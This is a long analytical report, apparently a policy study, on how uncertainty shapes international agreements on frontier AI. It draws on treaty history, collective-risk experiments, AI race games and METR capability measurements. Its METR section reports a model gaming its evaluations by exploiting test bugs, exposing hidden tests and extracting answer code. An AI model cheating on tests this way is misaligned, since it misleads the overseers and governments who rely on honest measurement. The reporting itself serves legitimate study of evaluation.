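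### NATO's enlargement and Russia's distrust

When NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, all former members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, it was deciding which states to trust with a promise of mutual defense. Kydd argues that the entry criteria identified the more cooperative candidates and gave countries that hoped to join a reason to cooperate. In his account, enlargement built trust with the new members but broke it with Russia.

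The two effects are connected because entry conditions help an alliance learn about its applicants but don't show an outside rival what the alliance intends. Russia could accept that Poland had met every condition and still be unsure why NATO wanted Poland as a member.

In Kydd's model, an outside power cannot tell whether the alliance is hostile. According to Koremenos and colleagues, the model shows that expansion provokes the outsider less when the membership criteria are stricter, and may even reassure it when they are strict enough. An aggressive alliance would want every useful ally, so turning candidates away is some evidence of more limited aims. Strict criteria can therefore reveal information about the alliance as well as about the candidates, provided the outsider believes the alliance is giving up something it would otherwise want.

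In a 1997 open letter to President Clinton, described by Kimberly Marten, 40 academics and former diplomats and security officials warned that NATO enlargement would strengthen Russia's nondemocratic opposition and weaken its reformers. Scholars disagree about how much of the later hostility enlargement caused. Marten thinks other causes were enough to produce the downturn in relations. Goldgeier and Itzkowitz Shifrinson (2020), in *Evaluating NATO Enlargement*, stress that any verdict depends on a judgment about what would have happened without enlargement.

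The evidence that doubts about preferences led NATO to set demanding criteria is also weaker than it appears. Duffield points out that Kydd derives this conclusion from a model in which he assumes different levels of uncertainty, without carefully examining how uncertain NATO's governments were.

Even on Kydd's reading, NATO was a favorable setting for screening because its members could withhold the main benefit from outsiders and broadly understood what they were offering. An AI agreement may lack both advantages. It could also repeat NATO's problem with Russia if it excluded a country able to build frontier systems, because that country might take its exclusion as a sign that the members meant to get ahead of it.

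### Paying to break a rule

Trade negotiators often worry less about their partners' motives than about future pressure at home. A government that promises to lower a tariff cannot know how hard its industries will later lobby for protection. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner 2001) models two countries that bargain over an agreement and then decide in each period whether to keep it. Shocks such as a price change or a new production method alter the political pressure in each country. Leaders know the current pressure at home but cannot predict future pressure in either country.

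In this model, a government that uses an escape clause incurs a penalty, and the other side tolerates the lapse because it may need the clause itself one day. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the WTO, a government that used the escape clause had to negotiate compensation with the exporting country or face equivalent retaliation.

The size of the penalty determines whether the clause works. Suppose a year of extra protection is worth 3 to a government in normal times and 10 when imports threaten a powerful industry. With a penalty of 6, the government uses the clause only in the bad years. With a penalty of 2, it uses the clause every year and the agreement achieves little. With a penalty of 12, it never uses the clause, and in a bad year it may abandon the agreement.

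Rosendorff and Milner find that greater domestic uncertainty makes escape clauses more likely, which supports F1. They also argue that these clauses make agreements easier to conclude, because states have less reason to fight over initial terms that they can later escape. A government that accepts the penalty for using an escape clause signals that it intends to comply in future. The penalty therefore serves part of the purpose of a demanding entry requirement, and it continues to provide evidence about members' intentions long after they have joined.

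The logic of escape clauses applies imperfectly to AI safety. The other side can calculate its losses from a temporary tariff and recover them. A government that suspended a safety rule to keep up with a rival might cause an accident that no payment could undo. Rosendorff and Milner note that some arms control agreements, including the Strategic Arms Limitation agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, have no escape clauses. In an AI agreement, an escape clause would be safer for a reporting deadline than for a limit on dangerous experiments.

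### The climate negotiations

Climate policy resembles AI more closely, because governments had to negotiate while the underlying science was incomplete. *Rational design in motion* (Thompson, 2010) follows the climate talks from 1995 to 2001. Almost every issue involves some uncertainty and almost every treaty includes some flexibility, so finding the two together is weak evidence that uncertainty led to the flexibility. Thompson therefore used meeting summaries, government documents and interviews to check whether negotiators worried about uncertainty, saw flexibility as a way to deal with it, and bargained over what form that flexibility should take.

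He identifies three unknowns: how severe global warming would be, how it would affect particular regions, and what each policy would cost and achieve. He thinks the last two were probably the greater obstacles, because they made it hard to estimate who would gain and who would lose.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialized countries to bring their emissions to an average of 5.2% below the 1990 level by 2008–12. It set targets for five years at a time, let them withdraw on a year's notice and provided for reviews based on the latest science. Every proposal that delegations submitted called for such reviews. The protocol also gave governments what Thompson calls "means flexibility", a choice of ways to meet the same target. They could cut emissions at home, plant forests, fund projects abroad or buy credits from one another.

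Thompson suggests that the kind of flexibility an agreement needs depends on the kind of uncertainty states face. If the uncertainty affects all states, as with the basic science, they need to be able to change the agreement itself. If it affects some states more than others, as with the cost of a policy, individual states need room to adapt within the agreement. For example, states might need to change an AI agreement if they discover that a whole class of systems is unsafe, and a country might need room to adapt if a safety rule costs its industry far more than it costs another country's.

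Thompson judges that F1 explains the 1997 text well, but not what followed. In that later period, governments had clearer estimates of their compliance costs, which were higher for the United States, Canada and Japan than for most of Europe. States with high costs increasingly used the case for flexibility to obtain easier terms.

The rule for bringing the protocol into force also gave reluctant states great leverage. Countries responsible for 55% of the industrialized group's emissions had to ratify. When the United States, with 36.1%, pulled out in 2001, Russia's 17.4% became indispensable, because the remaining countries accounted for only 46.5%. Russia threatened not to ratify, and the other countries raised its allowance for carbon absorbed by managed forests from 17.6 million to 33 million tons a year. Together with other concessions on forests and farmland, this reduced the average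 emissions cut from 5.2% to about 2%.

The European Union wanted the strictest terms but accounted for only 24% of the group's emissions, and the reluctant states were fairly open about what they wanted. Screening for good intentions would have done little to help, because the difficulty was a conflict of interests that everyone could already see. A handful of countries lead in frontier AI, so an agreement that needed all of them would give each one similar power to weaken the terms.

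The talks also show how hard it can be to tell one kind of uncertainty from another. Saudi Arabia asked for an evaluation of the economic and environmental effects of every proposal before negotiations began. As a binding treaty came closer, oil exporters, timber exporters and large consumers of fossil fuels increasingly emphasized what scientists did not know. The unknowns were real, but Thompson finds that some governments used them to bargain. A government that asks for more research before it accepts limits on AI may be unsure about the technology or may want time to build it.

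### A random sample of treaties

Eight chosen cases cannot show how common each kind of uncertainty is. Barbara Koremenos later built a dataset for that purpose, the Continent of International Law, from agreements drawn at random from four fields: economics, the environment, human rights and security. Koremenos (2009), a working paper that introduced the project, treats the three kinds of uncertainty as independent problems, so an agreement can involve any combination of them.

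Uncertainty about behavior affected more than half of the human rights agreements but few of the economic ones. Parties were most likely to try to resolve uncertainty about preferences in human rights agreements and never tried to in economic ones. This suggests that uncertainty about preferences, the problem that screening addresses, arises mainly in certain fields. The sample may understate that problem, however, because it includes only agreements that states concluded and leaves out cases where governments distrusted one another too much to negotiate.

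The clearest evidence on uncertainty about the state of the world concerns expiry dates. Koremenos's 2005 article, *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, tested a formal model on a random sample of agreements from the same four fields. Agreements were more likely to have a time limit when uncertainty was greater and when states were more averse to risk, and less likely to have one when it was burdensome. This supports F1 more strongly than the project's five case studies do, because Koremenos did not pick the agreements to suit the theory.

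The raw percentages are harder to interpret. According to Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* (2016), over 80% of economic agreements have a limited duration, compared with just over half of environmental ones. If environmental problems involve the most scientific uncertainty, F1 alone would suggest the opposite. Perhaps environmental agreements get their flexibility in other ways, such as the scientific reviews at Kyoto, or perhaps economic conditions change more often than the science does.

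In an earlier random sample of 149 agreements, 24% of human rights agreements had an escape clause, but only 5.4% of economic agreements did. Koremenos and colleagues cite these figures in reply to Alexander Wendt, who had suggested that states prefer rigid rules where they are guided by a sense of what is right. Rosendorff and Milner observe that almost all trade agreements have escape clauses, which is consistent with the low economic figure because trade agreements are only one kind of economic agreement.

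Agreements create common bodies less often than C1 and C2 might suggest. Koremenos reports in the book's opening chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent*, that the average agreement has a withdrawal provision but no escape clause, and creates no intergovernmental body. An AI agreement with its own inspectorate or research institute would therefore be unusual.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

Duffield doubts that the eight original studies could test the theory properly. Five of them concern economic matters, one concerns the environment, and none concern science or technology. Two are mainly formal modeling, and three deal with arrangements that poorly fit the project's own definition of a designed institution. By his count, that leaves two or three that could evaluate the framework systematically. Nine of the sixteen conjectures came up in no more than two studies.

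In the project's defense, Koremenos and colleagues drew up the conjectures before the case studies began, and they asked contributors to pay particular attention to negative results. They later dropped two conjectures. The first had strong empirical support but duplicated another conjecture. They dropped the second because its reasoning was poorly grounded, and it also had weak empirical support. They say neither omission affects the overall results.

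A deeper problem in determining which uncertainty dominates is measuring each one. States are always somewhat unsure of each other's aims and conduct, and of the world. Duffield warns that a researcher who records only whether an uncertainty is present will therefore find it everywhere, and that the project gave its contributors no guidance on measuring how much there was. Most of them recorded only presence or absence. These findings can link an uncertainty to a design, but they cannot rank one uncertainty above another.

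The later dataset is more systematic. The Continent of International Law publishes a glossary, the questions its coders answered and some of the reasons for their answers. Even so, analysts usually have to work out afterwards what states were unsure about. An analyst who knows that a treaty provides for inspections may be more likely to conclude that its negotiators feared cheating. Coding can also rely on broad categories. Thompson notes that Koremenos's 2005 article classified environmental agreements on reducing pollution as cases of high uncertainty, a label that reflects a treaty's subject more than its negotiators' doubts.

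Power and existing organizations also shape institutions, and Duffield faults the framework for giving them little room. States may prefer to reuse existing organizations because creating new ones takes a lot of resources. The European Payments Union, set up after the Second World War, shows the influence of power. The United States, which supplied the hard currency, established majority voting on the union's managing board, while each European government obtained a veto over the board's decisions in a wider organization. Someone who looked only at the European vetoes might attribute the whole design to uncertainty.

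The conjectures also omit an alternative to screening. Lisa Martin argued in 1992 that states unsure of one another's preferences may want a formal organization through which to exchange information. Duffield finds it puzzling that the project has no matching conjecture, given how much it emphasizes information elsewhere. If Martin is right, a government could accept that intentions are the main unknown in frontier AI and still favor an open agreement, with a common body that only helped members exchange information.

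### Technologies that negotiators do not yet understand

The historical evidence for revisable terms in frontier AI agreements is stronger than the evidence for selective membership. The evidence for revisable terms comes from five case studies, a random sample and records of what climate negotiators said, while the evidence for selective membership comes largely from one formal study of NATO. None of this evidence concerns a technology whose makers cannot fully explain how it works.

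Walter Mattli's study of commercial arbitration was the closest the 2001 project came to addressing new technology. He argues that firms using new production and exchange methods are likely to prefer flexible ways of settling disputes. But those firms could draw on long experience with contract disputes. Similarly, climate negotiators could name the main consequences of warming even when they could not say how large each would be, and scientific uncertainty diminished overall as the talks went on.

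A scheduled review is useful only if the parties learn what they need to know before the damage occurs. The Kyoto Protocol's five-year targets suited climate change, which develops over decades. For AI, a fixed review date could come too late if systems changed substantially within a single target period, or if developers discovered a dangerous ability only after releasing a model. An agreement could instead require a review after a specified event, such as a serious accident or a failed safety test. The parties would still have to choose those events in advance, which is difficult when no one can list all the ways a system might fail.

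Lack of understanding may also affect which designs governments consider. Duffield argues that beliefs about cause and effect influence how states define an issue and which institutional options they see. Governments that do not understand frontier AI may choose a familiar model, such as an alliance or an arms treaty, before they work out which uncertainty they need to reduce.

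## Experiments and simulation games

Researchers can rarely tell from treaty records which uncertainty shaped an agreement's design or made a deal fail, but in an experiment they can vary one uncertainty and hold the others fixed. However, the experiments are artificial, because the players are mostly students or paid online participants and a disaster in the game costs them only a few euros.

### Unknown damage and an unknown danger line

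In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, the economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany play a game about averting a shared catastrophe. Climate talks inspired the game, but the students did not know that. Ten groups of ten students played each of the game's four versions.

Each student received €31 and could spend €11 of it on poker chips for a common pool. Students could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the pool earned each member of the group €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost a much larger sum. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged their own contributions, but neither the proposals nor the pledges were binding.

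In the basic version, the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips and that missing it would cost each of them €15. The other versions made the loss uncertain (€10 to €20), the threshold uncertain (100 to 200 chips), or both. A computerized spinning wheel picked the unknown values after everyone had contributed.

| What the students did not know | Average target proposed | Average pool | Groups that averted disaster |
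|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The size of the loss | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about how bad the damage would be had no significant effect, but uncertainty about the threshold that triggered it cut contributions roughly in half, even though the students proposed higher targets. Only four of the twenty groups with an uncertain threshold bought enough chips to have any chance of avoiding disaster, and the best of them still faced an 80% chance of it.

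The rational design scheme counts both the uncertain loss and the uncertain threshold as uncertainty about the state of the world, but this result suggests that negotiators should separate them. In frontier AI, doubt about how much harm an uncontrolled system would do resembles the uncertain loss, while doubt about how capable a system can become before its developers lose control of it resembles the uncertain threshold.

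### Why wanting to avoid disaster is not enough

The difference comes from the effect of a single chip. When the threshold is 150, an equal share is 15 chips, which costs €6. If the other nine students buy their shares, a student who leaves out one expensive chip saves €1 but causes a loss of €15. Each student therefore benefits from keeping to the plan as long as the others do. In his theoretical work on climate treaties, Barrett describes this as nature enforcing the agreement. Making the size of the loss uncertain changes little, because the average loss is still €15.

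When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the group is safe only if everyone buys all 20 chips. Each student would then finish with €30, compared with €16 if nobody bought any. But a student who leaves out one expensive chip saves €1, loses the €0.05 it would have earned, and raises the probability of disaster by one percentage point, which is an expected loss of €0.15. The student is therefore €0.80 better off on average. The same calculation applies to every student and every expensive chip. In the version where only the threshold was uncertain, 36% of the students bought exactly ten chips, the number available at the low price, and 30% bought none.

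No one in this game gained from the disaster, and the students knew they all had the same monetary stakes. Screening out players with hostile aims would have excluded no one from the ten-member groups, and the groups would still have failed.

Greater concern for each other's money could have saved the groups. Once the pool is within the uncertain range, one more chip is worth €0.20 to each of the ten members, or €2 to the group, so a student who cared about the others' money as much as their own would pay €1 for it. Even valuing another student's euro at about 45 cents would be enough. An AI agreement might likewise need members who would make real sacrifices to protect other countries. That willingness is much harder to screen for than a wish to avoid catastrophe, which almost every government can honestly claim.

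Uncertainty about the threshold also affected trust. When the students knew the threshold, 98% contributed at least as much as they had pledged, but 82% contributed less when they did not know it. Their questionnaire answers indicated that they trusted one another more when the threshold was known, because they could see that the others had a strong reason to keep their word. Some of the distrust between governments over AI might also come from uncertainty about the danger, in which case better knowledge of the danger would reduce it. The students' aversion to risk had no discernible influence on their behavior.

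### How much narrower the uncertainty has to be

If uncertainty about the threshold is the obstacle, research might remove it. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how precise that research would have to be. They used the same game with 500 students and five threshold ranges, all centered on 150. The table's second column, calculated from the game's rules, gives the expected value of an expensive chip to the student who buys it when the pool is within the uncertain range.

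| Possible thresholds | Value of a €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avert disaster | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05, if it completes the pool | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Theory predicts that cooperation will fail when the range of possible thresholds is wider than about 16 chips, because a contributed chip is then worth less than it costs. The results fit this prediction. When the threshold was between 145 and 155 chips, even the six groups that were not certain to be safe had at least a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. When it was between 140 and 160, every group failed to avoid disaster. The figures for the known threshold and for the widest range match those published in 2012, so they probably come from the same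 groups and are not a replication.

Governments would learn about a danger gradually, after years of deciding without that knowledge. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, studied this situation with 240 staff, students and others from the University of Western Australia campus. Groups of six played for ten rounds. Each player began with $40 and could contribute up to $4 a round. If the group's total contributions fell short of a threshold, every player lost 90% of their remaining money.

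Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range to either $84–156 or $108–132. Of the groups that knew the threshold, 90% contributed at least $120, compared with 30% of the uncertain groups that received no warning, 40% of those given the wider range and 70% of those given the narrower one.

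The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. Its effect on the number of groups that succeeded was not statistically significant, but with only ten groups in each version, a real difference could easily go undetected. Even after that warning, only 20% of the groups reached $132, which would have guaranteed their safety at a cost of $22 per player.

All these players knew the probability of each possible threshold. In a related experiment, players cooperated least when they did not know these probabilities, which is closer to the situation with frontier AI. Early signs that members were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly helped groups without this information cope.

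For an AI agreement, these findings support joint research, but better estimates of when systems become dangerous might do little for cooperation until they were quite precise. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that climate science can become that precise and recommend changing the incentives directly. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did so by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. These restrictions were meant to persuade every state to join, unlike screening, which is meant to keep unsuitable states out.

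The comparison with AI is limited because contributions in these games add up, so a generous player can make up for a selfish one. If one developer could cause an AI catastrophe alone, other developers' caution would not compensate. But that developer would also know that its own restraint was decisive, whereas the students did not know this about their own contributions.

### An AI race between strangers

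The threshold games model a shared danger but not the pressure to get ahead of a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied that pressure using Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants. The 340 people who completed the experiment played in pairs, as competing companies developing a technology. About 44% were South African and 11% Polish.

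In every round, both companies chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more units of experimental money in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The company in front at the end won 100 units, and tied companies split the prize.

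Unsafe moves carried a risk only at the end of the game, when a company that won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of the company's moves that had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. A company that always played Unsafe against a rival that always played Safe would earn 121.6 units over nine rounds. It would keep them nine times out of ten if the maximum was 10%, but only once in ten if it was 90%. Two companies that always played Safe would each earn 59 units with no risk of a setback.

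Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. Participants played Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%. Their appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among gambles, did not predict how often they played Unsafe. The researchers later added the 10% version, which differed significantly from both others. According to one figure caption, the riskier versions had more Unsafe play, but the regression estimates and discussion indicate that they had less.

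The paper's best-known claims come from exploratory analyses that followed these null results. The clearest pattern was imitation. The odds that a participant would play Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the opponent had just done so. Participants who began with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to play it later.

The evidence that falling behind leads to Unsafe choices is weaker than the title suggests. In the most detailed regression, participants who were further ahead played Unsafe less often, but this estimate applies to rounds after both sides had played Safe and was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048). It was no longer significant when the researchers left out the first move. In the type of analysis they had preregistered, neither race position (*p* = 0.064) nor the opponent's last move (*p* = 0.057) was significant at the usual 0.05 level. The researchers caution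 against interpreting these associations as causal.

If the pattern of imitation is real, it matters for membership rules, because a government admitted for its caution might become less cautious once another member cut corners. Participants' measured appetite for risk was only weakly related to their conduct in the race, and their rival's behavior predicted it better. However, appetite for risk is not the same as intention, and the experiment did not measure whether participants wished their rivals harm.

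The experiment also provides little evidence about which uncertainty matters most. It varied the size of a known risk but not how well participants knew it, and both sides could see every past move. A setback hurt only the company that suffered it, so participants had no shared disaster to avoid.

### Language models in the same race

Researchers increasingly use language models as cheap substitutes for human players. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Are More Diverse* by putting seven models in the same race as human participants and comparing the two groups.

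Over the first five rounds, humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but the opponent's last move, by far the best predictor of a human's next choice, predicted little about GPT-5.4-nano's.

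Individual models also behaved more uniformly than people. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. Humans used all eleven, while all of Claude Opus 5's sequences fell into two and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

Instructions had a much larger effect on the models than personality had on people. In the models tested this way, describing a company's executive as highly risk-seeking instead of highly cautious raised the rate of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points. Simulations of governments that use language models may therefore mainly reflect the caution or aggression written into the prompt.

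It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. A model can evidently produce a plausible series of moves without understanding how the race is progressing, so these results are poor evidence about how governments would reason.

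### How people read a rival's signals

Screening works only if the applicant's act is costly and the existing members interpret it correctly. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) found that people tend to accept information that fits their existing beliefs and dismiss information that does not, and that this affects how they interpret costly signals. In the standard theory, by contrast, the cost alone makes a signal credible.

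The bias can also make people believe threatening signals more readily than reassuring ones. In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on Americans, respondents treated the mobilization of even a small part of a foreign army as a credible sign of aggression, but did not treat the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. By analogy, one new data center might convince a suspicious public that a rival was racing ahead, while a pause in training might not convince it that the rival was holding back.

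Some of this caution is reasonable. Suppose, hypothetically, that a sincere state would accept intrusive inspections 90% of the time and an insincere one 30% of the time. If a state accepts, an observer who thought it 80% likely to be sincere should raise that estimate to 92%, and an observer who started at 20% should raise theirs to 43%. Both have learned from the state's acceptance, but they still disagree.

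Motivated reasoning is a further obstacle. If the distrustful observer decides that an insincere state would probably have accepted anyway, with probability 0.8, the observer's estimate that the applicant is sincere rises only from 20% to 22%, even though the applicant has accepted the full terms of admission. Screening is then least informative for the governments that most need reassurance.

### How far the players can stand in for governments

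The threshold experiments apply best to governments, because the mechanism they test depends more on incentives than on personality. A government faces the same temptation as the students in the experiments if its own restraint requires it to give up a great deal and reduces the probability of disaster only slightly. Barrett and Dannenberg also note that countries had pledged smaller emissions cuts than their own climate goals required. This fits the experiment, though the conflicts of interest in the Kyoto talks would also explain it.

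The size of the effects is much less likely to transfer to governments. When the range of possible thresholds was wide, the students contributed about half as much as when they knew the threshold, although theory predicted that they would contribute nothing. Governments might be more calculating than the students, or they might feel more obliged to keep a public promise. They also differ greatly in wealth and power, whereas the students were all in the same position. The students could not negotiate for years, pay a reluctant partner or retaliate against one that broke its word, as governments can.

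In a large experiment on how people judge an adversary's resolve, Kertzer and his co-authors found that groups started with higher estimates than individuals and revised them less when given new information. Leaders usually decide with advisers, so experiments on individuals may understate how slowly governments revise their judgments. Unlike leaders, survey respondents also have no access to intelligence reports or private diplomacy, and they bear no responsibility for a mistake.

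### Intelligence Rising

Simulation games offer more realistic roles and richer choices than experiments do, but researchers have less control over them. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise in which teams represent the United States, China and leading technology companies during the development of radically transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

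Each turn, the teams choose policies and allocate research effort without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep some of these decisions secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. Most games had 8 to 12 players, from groups such as university courses, think tanks, AI companies and insurers. Five took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common. In at least 39 games, some players worked on AI development or governance or had similar expertise.

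The facilitators report that technology companies usually raced one another and stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. Espionage was widespread, and in most games teams publicly denounced others for tactics they were secretly using themselves. A company might sign a treaty not to advance AI capabilities until safety research was complete, then continue the work covertly. In many races, the losing bloc used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system.

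Agreements came late in the games. Negotiations near the end usually failed to satisfy both states, and hasty deals often collapsed when someone defected. Prospects were best when states recognized the problem early, built trust over several years and agreed on rigorous verification. The facilitators also came to see guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and nondemocratic governments as critical to a good outcome. This view favors terms that rivals with different political systems can accept and weighs against limiting membership to states with similar values.

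These impressions are weaker evidence than the experiments. The facilitators did not vary one condition while holding the others fixed, so they cannot tell whether distrust, secrecy or technical uncertainty caused an agreement to fail. The three people whose recollections the paper reports also designed the game, ran the sessions, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the paper. They completed a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. They also regularly exchanged lessons, so their views are not independent.

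The rules also produced some of the patterns. The designers gave teams secret actions, which made deception easy, and had companies race ahead unless governments intervened. Even when every party kept an agreement to wait for safe AI, the facilitator typically still rolled dice to decide the outcome, partly to represent how hard it is to make such a system safe. The players' lesson that good faith might not be enough therefore came from an assumption the designers had built into the game.

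## Measurements and forecasts of AI: how much is unknown about the technology

In Barrett and Dannenberg's hardest games, the students knew that the danger line lay between 100 and 200 chips. Governments negotiating over frontier AI have no such range. Their uncertainty about the state of the world covers three questions that may need separate answers: what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving, whether they follow their developers' and users' instructions, and what a lead in AI would allow one state to do to another.

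### Three measurements of one model

The best-known measure of AI capability is the time horizon, which comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR estimates it by giving the model a large set of software tasks that people have also completed and fitting a curve to the results. A model with a time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours.

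In June 2026, METR (2026) calculated three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depending on how it scored the model's cheating.

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | – |

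Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case the model's interim submissions contained code that exposed a hidden set of tests, and in another the model extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

Scoring cheating as failure measures how well the model works within the rules, but it may understate what the model could have done honestly. Scoring it as success measures the model's ability to pass by any means. Excluding it discards the results of several especially informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* (2026) equates 270 hours with nearly seven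 working weeks.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model would not fully automate AI research and development, because the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had shared suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. A poor measurement can therefore be good enough for a particular decision, although METR's conclusion depended partly on what OpenAI chose to share.

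Besides cheating, a shortage of sufficiently hard tasks makes AI performance difficult to measure. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could establish an upper limit. The estimate was twice that of the previous leader, released only two months earlier, but Lee could not say whether progress had accelerated or the jump was a statistical artifact.

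### Minutes, hours or decades

Harder tasks would help find the upper limit, but they would not settle how well the tasks represent real work. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the original tasks were unrealistic and that the human completion times came from a small, biased sample. METR had already listed some differences from real work: a computer could score every task, no task involved working with or against other agents, and mistakes had serious consequences in only a few tasks.

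Forecasts of AI capability also depend on how reliable the work has to be. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts a 50% time horizon of years to decades at the end of 2026 for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the forecast time horizon for these tasks is something like hours or days.

Records from inside AI companies give much shorter time horizons than extrapolations from benchmark scores. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam calculates from such records that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible assignments and faulty tools. The benchmark extrapolations are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

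Some of this gap comes from which humans the AI is compared with. METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist might do the same job up to ten times faster. That could explain much of the gap but not all of it, and Naam attributes the rest to the messiness of real work. The company records are not a fixed test either, because researchers choose which jobs to give an AI.

Recent tests with more realistic tasks support his caution. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a set of long tasks in eleven fields, with an eight-hour limit per task. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), the best system, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of them, and every model scored zero in law. Even the ranking was uncertain, because safety filters blocked some of the work in three fields. Without those fields, GPT-6 Astra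 would have come first.

METR has also changed its tests, which now include much longer tasks and some that require judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results on November 20. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities continued to grow exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

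These results can all be correct, because they concern different tasks at different levels of reliability. An agreement that imposed duties on any model with a time horizon above, say, one month would have to specify the tasks, the success rate, the human comparison and the treatment of cheating. Otherwise, two governments could test the same model in good faith and disagree about whether the duties applied.

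### How fast systems are improving

The rate of AI progress determines how soon an agreement's terms go out of date. The most detailed evidence of that rate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the company's own capability index, the estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports. METR's overall judgment allowed for a wider range, from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Across that range, a year would bring as much progress as sixteen months to three years did at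 the old pace.

The causes are uncertain too. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but stressed how rough that estimate was. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models, was not responsible. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. If AI is the main cause, better models could speed up work on their successors, whereas progress driven mainly by spending might slow when money runs short.

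According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also acknowledged that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and had little confidence in that conclusion.

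### Forecasts more than twenty years apart

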